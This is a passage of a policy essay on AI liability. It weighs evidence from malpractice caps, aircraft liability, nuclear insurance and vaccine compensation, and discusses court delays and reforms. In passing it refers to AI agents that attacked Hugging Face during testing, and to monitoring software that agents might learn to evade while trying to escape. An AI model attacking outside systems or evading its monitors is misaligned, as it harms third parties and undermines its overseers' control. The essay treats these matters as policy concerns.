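Many American states have capped the damages that injured patients can recover for pain and suffering. If the threat of damages makes doctors careful, patients should suffer more avoidable injuries after a cap.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five states that introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in 26 states that did not introduce caps during the period studied. Engstrom, reviewing an early version of the study, reports that avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise noticeably. The researchers relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and could not rule out that some other change in the five states caused the increase. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022),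 also links caps to more preventable injuries.

Most other studies have found no such effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

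*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on damages generally do not harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect because its data are too imprecise to detect one. One of their examples avoids part of this problem because it involves a much larger change than a cap. Active-duty American soldiers can't sue over treatment at military hospitals. Their doctors order fewer tests, but researchers found no evidence that birth outcomes were worse.

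Changing the standard of care may affect safety more than changing the size of damages awards. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it worsened when states capped damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. For AI, this suggests that a clear ruling on which tests a careful developer runs could improve safety more than larger awards would, especially among developers with the weakest safeguards.

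Doctors are an imperfect comparison for AI developers. Insurance pays most of doctors' damages, and they have strong professional reasons to avoid hurting patients. Frontier developers have less insurance and more lawyers, so they may respond more to the threat of a suit than doctors do.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Liability can also affect how careful a product's users are. In 1994, Congress barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this cutoff as an experiment. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane it built 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety at that age probably comes from the owners and pilots, who have just lost the right to sue.

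The researchers sampled 20,000 aircraft from a registry of more than 210,000, covering 1982 to 2003. Half the sampled aircraft had been in an accident, so the researchers weighted the data to correct for this. Accidents became less likely once a plane passed the cutoff. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a summary of the published study, Tabarrok (2013) put the fall in probability at about 13.6 percent. Owners flew planes past the cutoff less, particularly at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

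The study deliberately holds manufacturers' decisions constant, so it can't show whether liability affects those decisions, including whether manufacturers designed later planes less carefully. The result is most relevant to AI when a customer controls much of the risk. For example, a hospital that expects the developer to pay for every mistake might supervise an AI agent less closely. That is a reason to reduce damages when the customer was careless too, as most states already do. The result is less relevant when an agent attacks a bystander's computer.

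### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the money now available for the public after an accident exceeds $16 billion. It comes in layers:

1. The plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
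2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether.
3. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can add about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't identify a source for money above the limit. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full contribution would take almost seven years.

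No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in 2024 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

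Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it guarantees victims money that an ordinary lawsuit might provide more slowly or not at all (Congressional Research Service (2018)). Both can be right, because the companies benefit from not paying for the risk above $16 billion even if no disaster ever happens. But without the limit, victims might get much less if a plant owner went bankrupt.

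It is harder to establish whether the limit makes owners less careful. An owner that causes an accident pays the same amount per reactor into the second layer as a careful owner, which weakens its incentive to prevent accidents. But because they all pay, each company also has a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an organization whose experts inspect members' plants. Owners have other reasons to be careful too, since they would lose a very expensive reactor in a serious accident and federal inspectors can shut a plant down. The industry's record is therefore not enough to determine the effect of the liability limit alone.

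Kierans and colleagues see the act as a model for AI, under which developers would accept strict safety standards in return for limited liability. Weil opposes this, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. A fund the size of the nuclear industry's would also cover less than 2 percent of the damage from a $1 trillion AI disaster. It could still help victims of smaller accidents, if regulators supplied the pressure for safety that a limit on liability removes.

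### Does liability punish developers for looking?

Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot encourages delusions in some users. If it runs a study that confirms the suspicion, the study can help a plaintiff prove causation. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages if the company doesn't fix it. If the developer never runs the study, a plaintiff has less evidence to find.

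Makers of chemicals and drugs have also been tempted not to look for dangers in their products, but regulators can require them to run tests. American AI developers have fewer such duties, and society depends on them to discover dangers that few outsiders can study. Strict liability wouldn't remove the temptation, because proof that a company knew about a danger could still increase the damages.

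Kierans and colleagues reply that good records protect a careful company. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation could substantially reduce a nuclear operator's liability. This is a good reason for a developer to record a danger it has fixed, but it is much less reassuring if the developer can't fix the danger without delaying a profitable release.

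Ramakrishnan suggests using extra damages to discourage developers from staying ignorant of the harm they cause. A developer that lost a case would owe more if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, and also if it had not hired independent investigators. A company could still investigate half-heartedly, and the penalty would apply only if a victim managed to sue and win.

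Another approach is to protect companies that act on what they find, as aviation authorities protect people who report mistakes. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already prevents plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. But the rule usually doesn't cover the investigation that led to the improvement, and California's version doesn't apply to strict products liability claims. Plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco could therefore try to use OpenAI's later changes to the product as evidence against the company.

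Developers still publish some unfavorable findings despite lawsuits. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But outsiders can't tell which studies the company decided not to run. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could fully remove the incentive to avoid such studies. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, with independent people checking that they do.

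### How developers have responded to lawsuits

The makers of chatbots have changed their products soon after being sued:

| Lawsuit | What the company did next | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies, October 2024 | Announced new protections for minors the same week | Heavy press coverage of her son's death |
| Two Texas families sue Character Technologies, December 2024 | Announced a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls within days | An investigation by the Texas attorney general |
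| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Introduced parental controls in September | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing in September |

The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but companies don't build such features in a few days, and OpenAI said some of its work was already under way. The suits may have affected when the companies announced or finished the changes more than whether they made them.

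Character Technologies made a much bigger change in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. It was also defending several lawsuits, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, so we can't tell from the announcement which pressure mattered most. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters the same month, after Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April, months before the Raines sued.

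Lawsuits can also make developers more careful through publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. If so, a suit can encourage care even when the damages are small or the company is insured. The effect is likely to be strongest for products that parents can stop their children from using, and weaker for internal deployment, which customers never see.

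Company filings offer little evidence that the prospect of being sued makes developers safer. Microsoft, for example, warns investors in its annual reports that problems with AI could lead to legal liability and harm its reputation. But securities law requires public companies to disclose important risks, and a warning helps a company defend itself if shareholders later sue. Microsoft therefore has reason to include the warning even if the risk of liability has never led it to delay a model or add a safeguard.

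Internal messages about why a company made a change would be better evidence, and plaintiffs may obtain them through discovery. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the threat of a lawsuit influenced even OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI improved its monitoring even though Hugging Face chose not to sue, but 15 state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records.

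## Are courts fast and expert enough, and what reforms would help?

The threat of damages gives a developer less reason to be careful if the company will have replaced its model several times before a court rules. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and by November 2026 the judge had not decided whether OpenAI could lawfully train ChatGPT on the newspaper's articles. Faster schedules, specialist judges and better evidence could help, and courts and agencies have tried versions of most of these reforms in other fields.

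### How delay can decide a case

The law professor Wilf-Townsend argues that slow courts gradually lose the ability to rule against AI companies. By one count, plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies by May 2026. Some stalled over which court should hear them, and in others the judge put off the main legal question until after discovery.

The industry keeps growing in the meantime. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in mid-2025 to nearly $20 billion by the end of March 2026. Together, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly as much in 2026 as Sweden's economy produces in a year.

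Most of the important legal questions about AI have reasonable arguments on both sides, and Wilf-Townsend thinks few judges will choose the answer that could wreck an industry of that size. Delay therefore favors whatever companies are already doing.

In the first months of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue doubled, the docket of the Times case (the court's numbered list of filings and orders) went from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266. The first was a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot, and the last was a letter about questioning an expert. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks Judge Stein to rule without a trial, became entry 1,496 on September 4. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) links to entries numbered above 2,460 on a separate docket that the court keeps for the whole group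 of about a dozen similar suits. Many of these filings are routine, so the totals measure how much the parties are fighting better than how long the judge is taking.

In March, Judge Stein also pushed back the deadline for the last briefs from October 16 to November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). He then accepted 56 more briefs from outsiders. If he sends any of the case to trial, the trial would probably be in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

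Other disputes involving AI companies have moved much faster:

| Case | What the court had to decide | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic against the Defense Department, California | Whether to block the government's measures temporarily | 17 days |
| Apple against OpenAI | Whether Apple could have some evidence early | Three months |
| Anthropic against the Defense Department, California | Whether the measures were lawful | Less than six months |
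| Anthropic against the Defense Department, D.C. Circuit | Whether the exclusion was lawful | Six and a half months |
| The New York Times against OpenAI | Whether training on articles is fair use | Undecided after almost three years |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Judge Stein. The government had already made its decisions about Anthropic, so judges could review them mostly from the written record. The emergency order in Lin (2026) was also modest. It restored the situation before the dispute and left the department free to switch to another supplier. A negligence suit over a safeguard requires far more evidence about what happened inside the company.

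Wilf-Townsend's claim that judges hesitate is the hardest part of the argument to prove. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup did not hold that training itself was illegal, but he let authors pursue Anthropic for using pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Alsup may have hesitated to rule against training, or he may simply have thought that the law allowed it. There is better evidence that the industry's importance has become an argument in court. In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers.

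Judges have less reason to hesitate over many safeguards than over an order to stop training, which could threaten a company's whole business. A ruling that OpenAI should have monitored a hacking test, for example, would cost the company little. Delay by the courts can also hold back the use of AI. Wilf-Townsend points out that health care companies may avoid useful AI tools until they know who is liable for mistakes.

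### The case for letting the law develop slowly

Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, see an advantage in courts deciding one case at a time. Judges can adjust common law as the technology changes, without committing everyone to an early guess about how AI will develop.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" was an early guess that proved wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the definition suits finished products but not models like those that attacked Hugging Face. A judge applying negligence law to the attack would not need such a definition.

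But common law develops only when courts issue rulings. *Garcia* settled before trial, as did a federal agency's case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software screened out older applicants. Jamison and Chelle acknowledge that litigation is slow and expensive, and that other companies must work out their duties from a patchwork of decisions.

### Faster schedules and early rulings

Judges can already speed up cases. Twitter sued Elon Musk in Delaware in July 2022 for trying to back out of buying the company. A week later, the judge ordered a five-day trial for October, and Musk completed the purchase before the trial could start. That dispute was mainly about one contract, and both sides could afford large legal teams.

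A short schedule would be harder on a person suing over a safeguard than on the developer, because the developer starts with most of the evidence. The news publishers say they needed more than two years to learn what OpenAI could search. A judge who shortens the schedule should therefore make the developer hand over its key records at the start.

Judges could also answer legal questions before the expensive work of gathering evidence. For example, a judge could first decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, which is mostly a question of law. If there was no duty, nobody would need to gather evidence on whether a warning would have prevented the attack.

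A federal judge can let the parties appeal an important legal question before trial if the answer might end the case sooner. A judge did this in 2025 in Thomson Reuters' suit against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a competing AI tool, but the suit was already five years old. An early appeal can also waste time if the appeals court decides it needs more facts.

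### Judges with technical training

Few American judges have much experience with AI. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. About a fifth formally banned AI in their chambers. The secure test site that Ho and Martin propose would be a cheap way to give judges more practice. Stanford's version serves nearly 40,000 people and needs one or two full-time engineers, some additional help, and tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models. Judges could use the site to see how models fail. For example, when Ho and Martin asked a model a legal question that misstated a precedent, it accepted the mistake and reasoned from it.

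Practice with a chatbot won't teach a judge to assess a developer's security, though. Nuclear regulators addressed a similar problem by putting scientists on the tribunal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for a single hearing examiner with legal training. Congress amended it in 1962 to allow three-member boards that included technical experts, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2013).

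These boards can refuse a license. In January 1984, one refused to license the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the owner's checks on contractors' work. An appeal board ordered more hearings, and the original board approved the plant later that year after further inspections. The five commissioners who run the agency can also overrule a board, so the boards are less independent than courts.

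Expertise has not made the boards fast. The law firm Orrick complains in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that hearings are long and costly, and that many of the problems have little to do with safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, the commission announced a rule meant to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. Hearings will start soon after a board accepts a challenge, before the agency's staff finish their review. The rule applies only to new cases, so nobody knows yet whether boards can meet the deadlines or whether opponents will have enough time to prepare.

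A tribunal like this would suit frontier AI only if developers needed a license.

Courts could instead share a standing panel of neutral experts. Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, has a pool of judges trained in fields such as biotechnology and physics, and can add one to a case that needs technical knowledge. Many also work as patent attorneys, which creates a risk of conflicts of interest. An AI panel would have the same problem, but judges would no longer each have to search for a court-appointed expert. The panel could also check its members' financial ties before a dispute arose.

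### The vaccine injury program

Congress created a specialist tribunal for vaccine injuries in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would cause shortages. People who believe a vaccine injured them file a petition against the government, and a special master decides it. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how the system works:

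- A table lists injuries associated with each of 16 types of vaccine. If a listed injury appears within the specified time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it.
- For other injuries, the person must offer a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.
- Nobody has to prove that the manufacturer was careless.
- A tax of 75 cents, charged on each dose for each disease it prevents, pays for the awards.
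- People must use the program before suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000. They can then accept the award or reject it and sue.

By August 1, 2026, people had filed about 30,000 petitions. The program had decided 26,670 of them and paid compensation in almost exactly half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run it. The program had paid about $5 billion to injured people and families, plus $650 million for lawyers' fees and costs. Lawyers can collect fees even if they lose, which helps people with small claims find a lawyer.

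The program is much slower than Congress intended. The law sets a target of 240 days, but a 2014 government study found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Thousands of claims that vaccines cause autism accounted for part of the delay, and other petitions took about three and a half years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). HRSA now puts the average at two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, who had more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025, or over 400 each.

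People can leave the program and sue if the special master misses the deadline, and some lawyers plan from the start to do this. One lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions, many so that clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine.

Claims for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate program, where agency staff decide them. It had compensated 90 of 14,760 claims by June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The comparison is rough because many people did not supply the required medical records, but moving claims out of court doesn't guarantee that people will be paid.

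A similar fund could compensate people harmed by chatbots without years of litigation. But it would need a list of injuries chatbots are known to cause, and researchers don't yet have one. It would also do little to enforce safeguards, because a special master doesn't have to examine the manufacturer's conduct, and a flat tax costs a careful company as much per dose as a careless one. Congress would need a separate way to investigate developers if it copied the program for AI.

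### The science court

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious institution in 1967. Scientists on opposite sides of a public controversy would present evidence and question one another before a panel of scientific judges. Banks (1980) writes in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* that the judges would be impartial scientists from neighboring fields. In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) wanted them to decide only the facts and leave policy to elected officials. A presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea in 1976.

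Critics called the idea of a science court naive and authoritarian, and the full experiment never took place. Minnesota's governor proposed one in the late 1970s to examine the health effects of a power line. Farmers who opposed the line wanted to discuss whether the state needed it, and the two sides never agreed on a hearing.

The closest working example may be the Food and Drug Administration's board of inquiry on the sweetener aspartame. In 1980, three independent scientists advised against approving it until further research had ruled out a risk of brain tumors. The agency's commissioner disagreed with their reading of the evidence and approved aspartame the following year, so separating facts from policy did not prevent a dispute about the facts.

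A science court could still answer some useful questions about AI, such as how often a type of monitoring software misses an agent's attempt to escape. It could not decide whether a developer was negligent, because that also depends on how much risk and expense is reasonable. Its findings would need regular updates, since newer agents might learn to evade software that caught earlier ones.

### Better evidence

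Even an expert judge can do little if the developer has deleted its logs. LawAI wants California to amend SB 53 to require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder for them to avoid a duty to report by not looking for incidents.

LawAI proposes amending SB 53 to let California's Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, make a developer investigate specific questions, and bring in outside experts to examine the developer's systems. The law currently gives the office none of these investigative powers. Under the proposal, the office could also publish its findings and confidentially warn other developers with the same weakness.

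The Hugging Face attack shows why such powers would matter. METR and Redwood could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A state investigator could demand transcripts from other dates and ask how the agents' behavior arose in training. But AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) doubts that states have enough technical staff. The preservation duty would also need limits, or developers might have to keep millions of private conversations for years. And companies might cooperate less if California let injured people use the office's conclusions in court. Federal law keeps crash investigators' conclusions out of damages suits partly for this reason.

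Employees can alert investigators to evidence that the investigators would otherwise miss. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill that would extend protection nationwide and let workers punished for reporting recover double their lost pay. That remedy would be stronger than what workers can get under SB 53, which offers no damages.

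Developers may also need a reason to report their own mistakes. LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. Regulators could go further and protect these companies from penalties, as aviation authorities do for pilots who report their own mistakes. The protection should not cover deliberate violations, or a company could break a rule on purpose and escape punishment by reporting it.

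### Legal shields and a right to sue

Some reformers would protect developers that pass an outside audit. AI Frontiers describes SB 813, a 2025 California bill that proposed to shield companies from liability if they met third-party standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* supports a similar arrangement, and Wilf-Townsend lists safe harbors and independent auditors among the alternatives to slow litigation. Developers would get clearer rules without waiting for a jury to decide what reasonable care requires.

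Weil objects to copying the Price-Anderson Act because nobody knows how to make such models safe, and that objection applies here too. AI Frontiers adds that qualified auditors are scarce and that companies might produce paperwork without becoming safer. An auditor that developers choose and pay also has a reason to be lenient.

A liability shield can make it harder for injured people to get compensation, as happened with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. The following year, a federal judge dismissed suits over a Medtronic heart wire that could fracture. Medtronic later settled for $268 million, but by then the patients had lost most of their bargaining power.

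Connecticut's protection is weaker, because its approved organizations' findings won't automatically defeat a claim. This seems safer while audits are new, because an injured person can still show that the auditor missed something.

Rhode Island's S0358 would instead make developers easier to sue. Under the 2025 bill, people injured by a model they had not used could claim compensation if its conduct would be negligent or intentional in a human. The developer could be liable even if it had been careful. If the claim required intent, the court would presume that the AI had it unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill was still in committee when AI Frontiers published its article in June 2025.

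AI Frontiers argues that relying heavily on liability is premature and that Congress should set uniform rules. A new right to sue would do little to reduce delay unless courts heard the cases faster.

### Courts as a backup for a regulator

Wilf-Townsend would keep private lawsuits but recommends that lawmakers avoid relying on them to establish the basic rules, and use agencies, auditors or clear statutory limits where possible. This is persuasive for safeguards that developers need before an accident, because an agency could require live monitoring of hacking tests at every company, not just at one that someone has sued.

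A regulator's rule would also simplify later lawsuits. Jurors could ask whether the developer had followed the rule and, if not, whether the violation caused the harm. They would not have to decide from competing expert testimony whether a careful company would have monitored its agents.

But regulators can be slow too, as the nuclear hearings show, and they can miss or tolerate dangers. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Regulators got DuPont's records on C8 because a farmer's lawyer had obtained them in a lawsuit. A law creating an AI regulator should therefore still let injured people sue, even when the developer followed the agency's rules.
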